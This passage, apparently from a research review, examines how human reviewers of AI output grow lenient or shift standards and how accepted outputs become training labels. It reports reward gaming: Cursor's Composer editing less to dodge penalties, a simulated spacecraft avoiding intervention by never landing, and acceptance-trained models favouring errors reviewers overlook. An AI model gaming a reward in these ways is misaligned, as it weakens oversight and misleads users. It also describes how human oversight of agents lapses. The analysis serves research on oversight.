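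Reviewers with too much to read have a good reason to let a tool choose where they look. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents had used AI comments to understand a pull request or guide their attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool designed to point reviewers to particular regions within files. The tool chooses these regions based on the kinds of concern that human reviewers act on, so it may be weakest on problems they have always tended to overlook.

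Redirected attention can also be an advantage. If a bot reliably catches small mistakes, people can spend their time on whether the change is a good idea. Most of Newman and colleagues' respondents (71%) said that their reviews had shifted towards such higher-level questions. But 54% said that the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. People who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because those with the heaviest loads were the most likely to try it.

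Some developers have the opposite reaction and ignore the bot. One interviewee said that people were going to ignore the first versions of the company's review bot because they were "super noisy". In the survey, 45% of respondents said that at least half the time, authors did not engage with AI comments on their code. Only 4% said that they mostly ignored AI comments on code they were reviewing, and 89% had checked whether such comments were valid. Authors may really ignore AI comments more often than reviewers do, or people may notice inattention more easily in others than in themselves, just as the clinicians missed their own.

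A reviewer who ignores a bot searches as usual but loses whatever the bot found, while one who reads every comment may have little time left to search elsewhere, particularly if many of the comments are trivial. It is still unclear which problem is more common. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still called for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and reliance on automation.

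## How standards change with repetition and as errors become rare

Most of the experiments described so far lasted one or two sessions, which is too short to show whether someone who reviews a machine's output for months gradually lets more errors through.

### Seven months of reviewing AI agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* is the most direct study so far of how standards change with repetition. It uses 207 days of public records from 2025, taken from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (roughly, bookmarks from other users). Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as Copilot and Devin. Reviewers could approve the changes, ask for more, or only comment. The researchers sorted the 11,429 reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten groups.

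| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

A pull request can go through several rounds of comments before someone approves it, and each round counts as a review. So the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code, and the rates could rise simply because agents needed fewer rounds.

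It is also unclear whether the latest tenth contains everyone's last reviews or mainly those of the busiest people, who may have had different habits all along. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews avoids this problem and gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, which is about what one would expect when a gradual change is averaged over two halves. By this measure, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% stayed the same. The typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so one or two decisions could easily move a person between groups, but the average shift is much too large to be chance.

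Most of the clear evidence concerns Copilot, whose approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. Devin's rose by an estimated 3.8 points, but the data are also compatible with no change, and too few people reviewed Codex and Cursor repeatedly to say much about either. However, among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since an improvement in one agent would be unlikely to affect how people treated the others.

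A general increase in leniency is an unlikely explanation, because approval of human code fell over the same period. The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had submitted to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human code (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of agents' code was about 10 points higher. However, these are monthly averages, and only 26 people had reviewed enough agents' code in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually. The study also doesn't explain why approval of human code fell.

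The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. This includes the time a request spent waiting for attention, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers became more careful. A reviewer might leave a request overnight and then approve it in thirty seconds. The researchers suggest that reviewers had growing backlogs and spent less time inspecting the code, but they measured neither.

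### Habit or justified trust

The researchers think the pattern best fits "reflexive habituation", in which people inspect less after many good experiences. An obvious alternative is that the agents improved. All four received updates during 2025, and a careful reviewer should let more pass when a machine makes fewer errors. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out because they didn't measure code quality.

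The researchers' main argument for habituation is that comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was stable commented as much as before. The researchers argue that if people had simply come to trust the agents for good reasons, they would have approved more but inspected just as deeply.

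Comment counts are a poor measure of inspection, because someone who reads good code closely and finds nothing wrong has little to say about it. Reviews that approve code probably contain fewer comments than other reviews at any time, so a higher approval rate would lower the average by itself. As a rough check, if approvals contained no comments, the other reviews would have averaged 1.40 comments in the earliest tenth (1.01 ÷ 0.721) and 1.37 in the latest (0.79 ÷ 0.576). On that extreme assumption, nearly all of the 22% fall comes from the larger share of approvals. A fairer test would compare the number of comments per approving review early and late.

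The researchers also report that approval depended on how many reviews a person had done and hardly at all on the date. This counts against improvements in the agents as the explanation, because an update reaches experienced and inexperienced reviewers on the same day. But a person's review count and the date rise together, and 17 reviews are very few for telling their effects apart. Experience could also improve the agent's work, since a developer who assigns its tasks and reviews the results may learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them.

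The remaining checks don't rule out an improvement in the agents' code either. Pull requests did not get smaller, but a change of the same size can be better written. Approval of human code didn't rise, which is what we would expect if only the agents had improved. The similar shifts across agents could have come from several companies improving their products in the same months.

Reviewers became more willing to approve agents' code, but it is unclear how much of this was a loss of care. Data on how often approved changes later caused bugs or had to be undone would help considerably. If the agents were improving, those rates should have fallen or at least held steady as approvals rose.

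### Annotators whose acceptance stayed flat

An experimenter can rule out improvement in the machine by keeping the model fixed. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) did this with one group of students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. (This is Tilman Beck, not the Beck of the emissions experiment.) Twenty-one students labelled German tweets according to whether they supported, opposed or neutrally mentioned government pandemic measures, or were unrelated to them. One group of seven saw no suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a fixed model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last group started with the same suggestions, but in the second round the researchers retrained a separate model for each student as the student worked.

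Tilman Beck and colleagues found that students' acceptance of the model's suggestions barely changed between the first and second rounds, going from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained ones. They had reasoned that students who grew to trust the model would accept more of its suggestions over time. The students also kept correcting typical mistakes, such as the model's tendency to label any tweet containing the word "measures" as a comment on government policy. One of these tweets was about a Hamburg bar that had fitted a working lock to its door.

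This is reasonable evidence that acceptance doesn't always rise when people repeat a task. But each student labelled only 200 tweets, which gave them little time to form a habit. The fixed model was 68% accurate on expert-labelled tweets held out of its training, so students saw wrong suggestions often enough to stay suspicious. A reviewer who sees one error in a hundred is reminded far less often that suggestions can be wrong.

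A flat acceptance rate also doesn't show that the students caught the same share of errors throughout. To measure that, the researchers would have needed enough wrong suggestions on tweets with known answers. They mixed in 60 expert-labelled tweets, but the fixed model had trained on these and got 97% of them right, leaving about two errors to catch.

One student in the group with retrained models spent less than a second per tweet on average and accepted almost everything. The researchers removed this student's labels, which was sensible because others would use the dataset. A company that doesn't record working times would probably keep such labels. The average for the remaining students doesn't measure how common this behaviour is.

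### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People can supervise coding agents in several ways, so they can give up one kind of check and do more of another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

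Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

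That is plausible, so a rise in automatic approvals alone is weak evidence of neglect. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people caught. In Anthropic's classification, about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed. People also have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that runs without asking, even if they watch it no more closely.

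The comparison is also partly between different kinds of people. Anthropic published it in February 2026 and included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Anthropic's data on its own staff include a measure of results, which the pull-request study lacks. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop in interventions was probably at least partly justified, but the figures don't measure what share of the remaining mistakes people noticed.

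Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's requests. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

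This is closer to direct evidence of habituation, because the planted command was dangerous whatever the agent's general quality. But each tester saw only one such command, so the figures for early and late in a session come from different people. If testers who clicked through requests quickly were also more likely to reach fifty of them, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than habituation. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

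The same article reports that users approved 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they hadn't stopped reading altogether. But people naturally change their minds when they see a plan, whereas a request to run a routine command mostly interrupts their work. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

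### Why people miss rare errors

One dangerous command among dozens of safe ones is also a rare target, and people tend to miss rare targets. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

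People in the second case would miss a larger share of targets but fewer in total. In 1,000 images, they would miss 3 of 10 targets, while people in the first case would miss 35 of 500.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. It may be stronger still for items that almost never appear. In a mobile game about airport security, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. (The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.)

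*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual two-part explanation. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before calling something a target, and they also stop searching sooner. For a reviewer, wanting more evidence means correcting less readily, which is partly what a careful reviewer would do anyway when errors are rare. Stopping sooner is more worrying, because someone who stops halfway down a page can miss even a glaring error in the other half.

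*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attention may matter more than repetition or the rarity of errors. Participants searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. The final data came from 60 people. Those with rare targets missed a larger share of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

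If this also holds for review, asking people to be stricter won't help much, because a person whose mind is wandering isn't applying any threshold. A run of good outputs would also be risky in itself, because people get bored when there is nothing to correct. However, the evidence depends on people's reports of their own thoughts. Dewis and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were right, to keep them from blaming mistakes on mind wandering, but participants may sometimes have guessed.

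### Why people can also become stricter

Rarity can have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue side of the range. After the first 200 dots, this share fell to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other. By the end, the group that saw fewer blue dots was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the other group had hardly changed.

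The finding held when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the drop was sudden. It also held when they asked people to judge the same dot in the same way each time and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The money seems to have weakened the shift without removing it, judging by the regression estimates. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

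In the experiment most like review, 84 students read 240 short research proposals and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry out each study. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students started rejecting ambiguous ones like those they had approved before. An ambiguous proposal might involve giving someone a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. The students could read at their own pace, and nobody told them the right answers.

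A translator whose machine now makes few real mistakes might similarly start correcting phrases they used to accept. Their undercorrection rate for borderline errors might even fall, but they would overcorrect more often. The number of edits would therefore fall by less than a manager would expect from the drop in errors.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same dots. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In both cases, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more dots blue when they didn't. Their threshold for calling a dot blue had shifted, since their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed.

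The researchers explain the difference by what people notice. Without feedback, people notice that they are answering "blue" less often, wonder whether they have become too strict about what counts, and compensate. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. Recent experience also matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just finished the part with feedback did not widen their category in the part without it.

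Later experiments support the role of feedback more than they support the widening. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and of abnormal blood cells in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback. Without it, their threshold didn't reliably move in either direction. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, however, found something like widening in a search for Ts among Ls. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more of them. The 98 who received none missed no more than usual but raised more false alarms.

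Dewis and colleagues' result doesn't fit this neatly, because their participants missed more of the rare targets even without feedback. In Cox's study, targets appeared in 20% or 80% of displays, whereas Dewis and colleagues used a rate as low as 10% and had people search for much longer. Perhaps the threshold depends on feedback, while boredom makes people miss targets with or without it.

### What this predicts for a machine that keeps improving

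In review, the rare target is a wrong output, so the predicted change in standards depends on the feedback reviewers get. An annotator who gets none is in the same position as Levari and colleagues' participants, and might become fussier as the model improves. If a supervisor returns each needless change, the annotator should become more lenient and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

In practice, feedback is usually late and one-sided. If a bug reaches users, someone may trace it to the person who approved the code, but nobody is likely to tell a translator that a sentence they rewrote didn't need rewriting. Hearing mainly about misses should keep people strict. In a simulated breast-screening task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report cancer too readily. But a reviewer who hears about a miss months later may respond much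 less. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of delayed or partial feedback still need testing.

The field evidence only partly helps us choose between these predictions. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more and commented less, so if they were also becoming stricter, something else outweighed it. They may have become too lenient, or they may have relaxed only as much as better agents warranted. The study of German students doesn't test either effect, at least with the fixed model, because that model's error rate should not have changed between rounds.

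Judging a coloured dot that appears for half a second is also very different from reviewing a contract or a program, where the reviewer can reread, look things up and ask a colleague. The laboratory findings are good evidence that thresholds move when errors become rarer, and that telling people to be consistent doesn't reliably stop this. They are much weaker evidence of how far thresholds move in a particular office.

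### Losing a standard or finding a better one

A change in standards can also be an improvement, as the "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* often was. The nine practitioners in that study needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out some criteria only by grading, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. Language models have changed a great deal since 2024, but this difficulty comes from the people doing the grading. Someone who asks for a "friendly" summary may not know whether jokes are acceptable until they see one.

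For such tasks, holding people to their first standard would preserve their early misunderstandings. Suppose a translator at first changes every "carry out a restart" in a manual to "restart", but after a month leaves it alone. The log looks the same whether they have learnt that the client prefers the longer phrase, have stopped noticing it, or have read it so often in the machine's drafts that it now seems normal.

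One way to tell these apart is to give the translator some of their early sentences again, mixed with new ones and without their old corrections, and ask them to take their time. If they now correct the phrase, they still hold the standard and their attention had slipped. If they leave it and can point to the client's style guide, they have probably learnt that the client accepts it.

The case is harder if the translator leaves the phrase and says, perhaps sincerely, that it reads well. Participants in Levari and colleagues' study shifted their standards even when they were trying to be consistent, so people probably can't tell by introspection whether repeated exposure has changed theirs. A second translator who knows the field but hasn't worked with this machine could judge the phrase. If the second translator objects, somebody still has to find out whether the first has become used to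 the machine's wording or knows something about the client that the second doesn't.

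## How an accepted output becomes a training label

A phrase that a translator leaves alone may later help train the machine that wrote it. For example, a translator editing "The filter must not be changed", the mistranslation from the German manual, types "replaced" over "changed" because the client prefers it, but misses the reversed meaning and presses Ctrl+Enter. The translation memory now pairs the German sentence with "The filter must not be replaced". If the agency later fine-tunes its translation model on the memory, meaning it continues the model's training on these pairs, the model learns to give that English sentence as the translation.

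### What training does with unedited words

In the standard method, as Kreutzer and colleagues set it out, a corrected sentence counts as a perfect translation. Training adjusts the model to increase

log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the source sentence, y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the corrected translation, and p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the source and the words before it. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote a word, so "replaced", which the translator typed, has the same weight as "must not", which the translator overlooked.

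The two words affect the model differently, however. Training raises a word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word, so it changes little where the model was already confident. If the model gave "not" a probability of 90% and "replaced" only 5%, the correction raises its word's score 9.5 times as much as the overlooked error does. The error mostly reinforces what the model already does, but it still counteracts other examples in which someone corrected the mistake.

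A reviewer can also mark wrong words without correcting them, which gives each word's term in the formula its own weight. In the scheme that worked best for Kreutzer and colleagues, marked words had a weight of −0.5, which makes them less likely, and unmarked words had +0.5, which makes them more likely. An earlier scheme by Petrushkov and colleagues used 0 for marked words and 1 for unmarked words, so the errors people had found contributed nothing to training, while all other words became more likely, including the errors people had missed.

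Models can still improve when trained on such data. Kreutzer and colleagues adapted a general translation model to TED talks using about 1,000 corrected or marked sentences. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 23.9 to 24.6 with either kind of feedback. Random marks also produced small gains on two of the three measures, so not all of the improvement came from people's judgement.

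Other methods give unedited text less credit. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators mark passages they like or dislike and explain why. The model rewrites the disliked passages one at a time and is trained to prefer each version to the one before. Text that nobody marked appears in both versions, so the model learns little about it from the comparison.

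Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from a log of a writing assistant's drafts and users' edits. They call an untouched draft an "empty edit", and its effect depends on the method:

| Method | What the model learns | Effect of an untouched draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | To reproduce the final text | The whole draft becomes a text to imitate |
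| Preference | To prefer the edited text to the draft | None, because the two are identical and cancel out |
| Cost | To write drafts that need little editing | The draft gets the best possible score |

The preference method would also ignore "must not" in the filter sentence, since the words before the first edit are the same in both versions. The cost method is the most vulnerable to fluent errors. If reviewers rarely notice a certain mistake, outputs containing it receive little editing on average, and the model may learn to favour them over accurate but clumsy ones.

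Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users need the text for themselves. That assumption is sensible for someone writing an email, but less so for a reviewer working through a client's manual, and needing the text doesn't help users correct errors they can't see. In their experiments, combining the methods worked better than using any one alone. The users were simulated, though, so the results provide little evidence about what people overlook.

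### What an acceptance can mean

A reviewer who accepts an output may have read and approved it, but they may also have left it unread, missed an error, or noticed an error and not cared enough to fix it. Only approval is good evidence that the output is right. Unread outputs are wrong as often as the machine's outputs in general. An error that a reviewer missed is probably hard to see, and one that a reviewer tolerated may have been harmless in an internal memo but would be a bad training example for a public website.

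Suppose that a machine gets 100 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, reviewers inspect half of the outputs, and inspection catches 80% of the errors. Reviewers never change a right output, and their corrections are always right. They inspect 50 of the wrong outputs and correct 40, which leaves 960 outputs unchanged:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted after inspection | 450 | 10 | 2.2% |
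| Accepted without inspection | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| All accepted outputs | 900 | 60 | 6.25% |

A company that assumes reviewers inspect everything would expect 20 errors among 920 accepted outputs, or 2.2%. The real share is almost three times as high. In general, if the machine's error rate is p, reviewers inspect a share a of the outputs, and inspection catches a share b of the errors, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

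p(1 − ab) ÷ (1 − pab).

The company's estimate is even further off if it doesn't know the machine's error rate and has to work it out from the corrections. It sees 40 corrections, assumes these are 80% of all errors, and concludes that there were 50 errors and 10 remain, when 60 actually remain.

The catch rate also differs between kinds of error. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, it was 82% for wrong digits and 31% for misapplied rules. If reviewers inspected half of the outputs and caught errors at those rates, about 59% of the wrong digits and 85% of the misapplied rules would end up in the training data.

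### Why these errors don't average out

A training set can contain many random mistakes without doing much harm. Suppose a thousand people translate a difficult phrase from scratch and 60% get it wrong, but no single mistake accounts for more than 10% of the answers. The right translation, at 40%, is still the most common, so a model trained on these answers would learn to give it the highest probability.

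The errors that reviewers accept all come from the machine. If it always translates the German "muss nicht" ("need not") as "must not", and reviewers correct 40% of these sentences, as in the example above, the other 60% keep the same wrong translation. A model that learns these proportions and gives the most likely answer will continue to write "must not". Ten times as much data would only make the estimate of 60% more precise. The overall figure of 6.25% does not show that the errors all fall on inputs the machine gets wrong.

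This applies to errors the machine makes consistently. If it mistranslates "muss nicht" only one time in ten, correct translations of the phrase will greatly outnumber the accepted errors, and training on this data should help. Even for a consistent error, one round of training may make the model less sure of its mistake, for instance if it gave the mistake a 90% probability before training and the mistake appears in 60% of the training examples, but this doesn't establish what happens over many rounds.

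### Feedback as a choice among options

Researchers who want machines to learn from people's behaviour need a rule for what each action reveals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general one: treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options with better results. The probability that a person chooses option c from the set C is

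P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over every option c′ in C,

where r(c) is the value to the person of what the machine does under that option, and β is how reliably they choose the best. If β is zero they choose at random. The algorithm sees the choice and works backwards to what the person must value.

In one example of learning from human choices, a person can switch a robot off or do nothing, which lets the robot carry on with its plan. The learning algorithm counts inaction as evidence that the person prefers the plan to stopping. Accept-unless-corrected review fits the same scheme, since the reviewer can either leave an output or correct it. But the algorithm's formula scores only the results of a choice and has no term for the effort of typing, so a reviewer who leaves an error because fixing it isn't worth the trouble seems to prefer the error.

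The inspection rate determines how much an acceptance should count. In the example, the odds that an output is right are 9 to 1 before review. If reviewers inspected everything, they would accept all of the right outputs and 20% of the wrong ones, so an acceptance would multiply the odds by 5, to 45 to 1. Since they inspect only half, they accept 60% of the wrong ones, and the odds rise only to 15 to 1. (These are the 2.2% and 6.25% from before, in another form.)

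The mistake grows with each acceptance of the same answer. Jeon and colleagues combine separate pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, assuming the pieces are independent given what the person values. After three acceptances, an algorithm that assumes full inspection puts the odds that the answer is correct at 1,125 to 1. They should be about 42 to 1, and even that is too high if all three reviewers would miss an error for the same reason.

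Jeon and colleagues warn that an algorithm may be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

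The algorithm learns the opposite of the truth when the person chooses the worst of the options it assumes they had. Suppose a translator with a deadline must either pass a doubtful sentence or deliver late. If the algorithm assumes the choice was between the doubtful sentence and a correct one, it infers that the translator wanted the error. It makes the same inference if the translator never noticed the error and so never considered correcting it.

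Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch in small simulated grid worlds. The median loss in performance was zero for every kind, so most mismatches did no harm. But the average loss was 2.06 for the kind that allows this reversal, compared with 0.23 and about zero for the two most similar kinds. A few very bad cases caused most of the 2.06 loss. They mostly drew the options at random, so these figures don't indicate how often reversals would occur with real reviewers.

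Research on robots provides some direct evidence that letting an action pass does not mean approving of it. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and took over when they wanted to. They tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress, and the quality of its current action was almost the same whether or not they took over. Their corrections were also often worse than what a well-trained robot would have done.

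Many methods learn from the moments when nobody intervenes. *MILE* (2025) proposes a model of when people intervene. It says that earlier methods weighted these moments by rule of thumb, and that none modelled why the person had not intervened. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that these methods need consistent interventions, which ordinary drivers can't be expected to provide.

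*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how training a machine only to avoid interventions can go wrong. In one task, a supervisor stopped a simulated spacecraft if it descended too fast near the ground, and the craft learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. The proposed remedy is to choose, among all the behaviours that avoid intervention, the one closest to what an earlier version of the model would have done. The reward for an action then becomes log π₀, the logarithm of the probability that the earlier model gave it.

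This improved performance across many kinds of supervision, which makes sense if the earlier model had already learned something useful about the task. But it also makes the model's earlier prediction the training target wherever people don't object.

### Code assistants and chatbots that learn from users

Code completion reverses the usual default, because a suggestion disappears unless the programmer presses Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor trains its completion model on these responses. In their simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

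0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion when the chance is above 25%. A wrong completion that 60% of programmers would accept earns 0.35 on average, while a right one that looks odd and has a 20% chance loses 0.05.

The actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day and needs about two hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Cursor trained the model for acceptance, so these results show that the method works, but not that the accepted code contains fewer bugs.

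Treating silence as rejection can also produce wrong labels. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, documentation for a training toolkit, gives the example of an editor that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The editor would record a rejection even if the programmer was still thinking or had looked away.

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses, and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report that in a test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit may remain because it is good or because nobody has reread it.

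Cursor also reports that Composer learnt to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. Cursor argues that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get work done. That is probably true when code visibly fails, but an error that users don't notice also escapes any penalty, and it wouldn't show up as a drop in editing.

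Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users for training unless they opt out, including "outputs accepted or modified by you" (*Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy*, 2026). Business and Enterprise accounts are exempt. GitHub does not disclose how it turns an acceptance into a label, or whether an accepted output counts for more if the user later edits it.

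Not all of GitHub's training has used accepted outputs as labels. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes a model that learnt from volunteers' recorded editing sessions and then from scores given by a large language model. An earlier attempt to train on pull requests had failed, partly because they show only the final code and contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone. But GitHub tested new versions on users and tracked acceptance before deciding which to release, so acceptance can influence a product even when it isn't a training label.

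Meta used signals from users more cautiously in its chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to predict each type of user reaction, recording a 1 if the reaction occurred and a 0 if it didn't. A user who does nothing is therefore recorded as a 0 in both the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and counts as having neither liked nor disliked the reply.

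Nie and colleagues found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences and used only two of the signals, a thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation, to help select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes heart reactions more favorably, as rare but unambiguous and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

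These published accounts may not be typical. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) note in *Mellum*, a report on JetBrains' completion models, that most commercial coding assistants are closed services whose models are undisclosed or restricted. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain mention a filter found in Copilot in 2022 that hid suggestions with low scores. They think it predicted whether users would accept a suggestion, but nobody outside GitHub knows what signal it was trained on.

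### Edited answers and raters who see an AI's opinion

Chat models also learn from paid annotators who compare answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose the better of two answers and could then improve it by editing it or asking the model to revise it. Some of the data therefore ranked the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. A false statement that the annotator overlooked in the chosen answer would also be in the top-ranked version.

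Annotators may also see an AI's opinion before they judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind, in which people checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, on which people working alone did better than it did.

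When the AI was right about one of these sentences, people without help were right 71.3% of the time, and people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people without help were right 61.5% of the time, and people who saw all three did significantly worse. People who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than people without help when it was wrong.

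In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and did better without help, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. So a laboratory that tests its rating tool once, with new raters, could keep using it after it has started making their labels worse.

Jain and colleagues also got the most accurate labels by combining people and AI. They used the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and gave the other sentences to people who could see the AI's evidence. This made 91.3% of the labels correct. The AI alone labels about 85% of the sentences, but the record can at least show which ones. Jain and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not train a model on them.

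*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes showing raters an AI's critiques to help them oversee more capable models. It warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Laboratories seldom publish how much of their preference data comes from raters who saw an AI's opinion first, so outsiders can't tell how many of those labels repeat the AI's opinion.

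## Whether retraining on accepted labels moves the target toward the model

Companies usually retrain their models. Each model proposes labels, people review them, and the reviewed labels train the next model. Beck and colleagues warn that errors reviewers accept can carry over from one model to the next. But reviewers also correct some errors in every round, so the errors might instead disappear over time. The outcome depends mainly on how many errors reviewers accept and whether their own standard shifts as they work.

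### A two-line model

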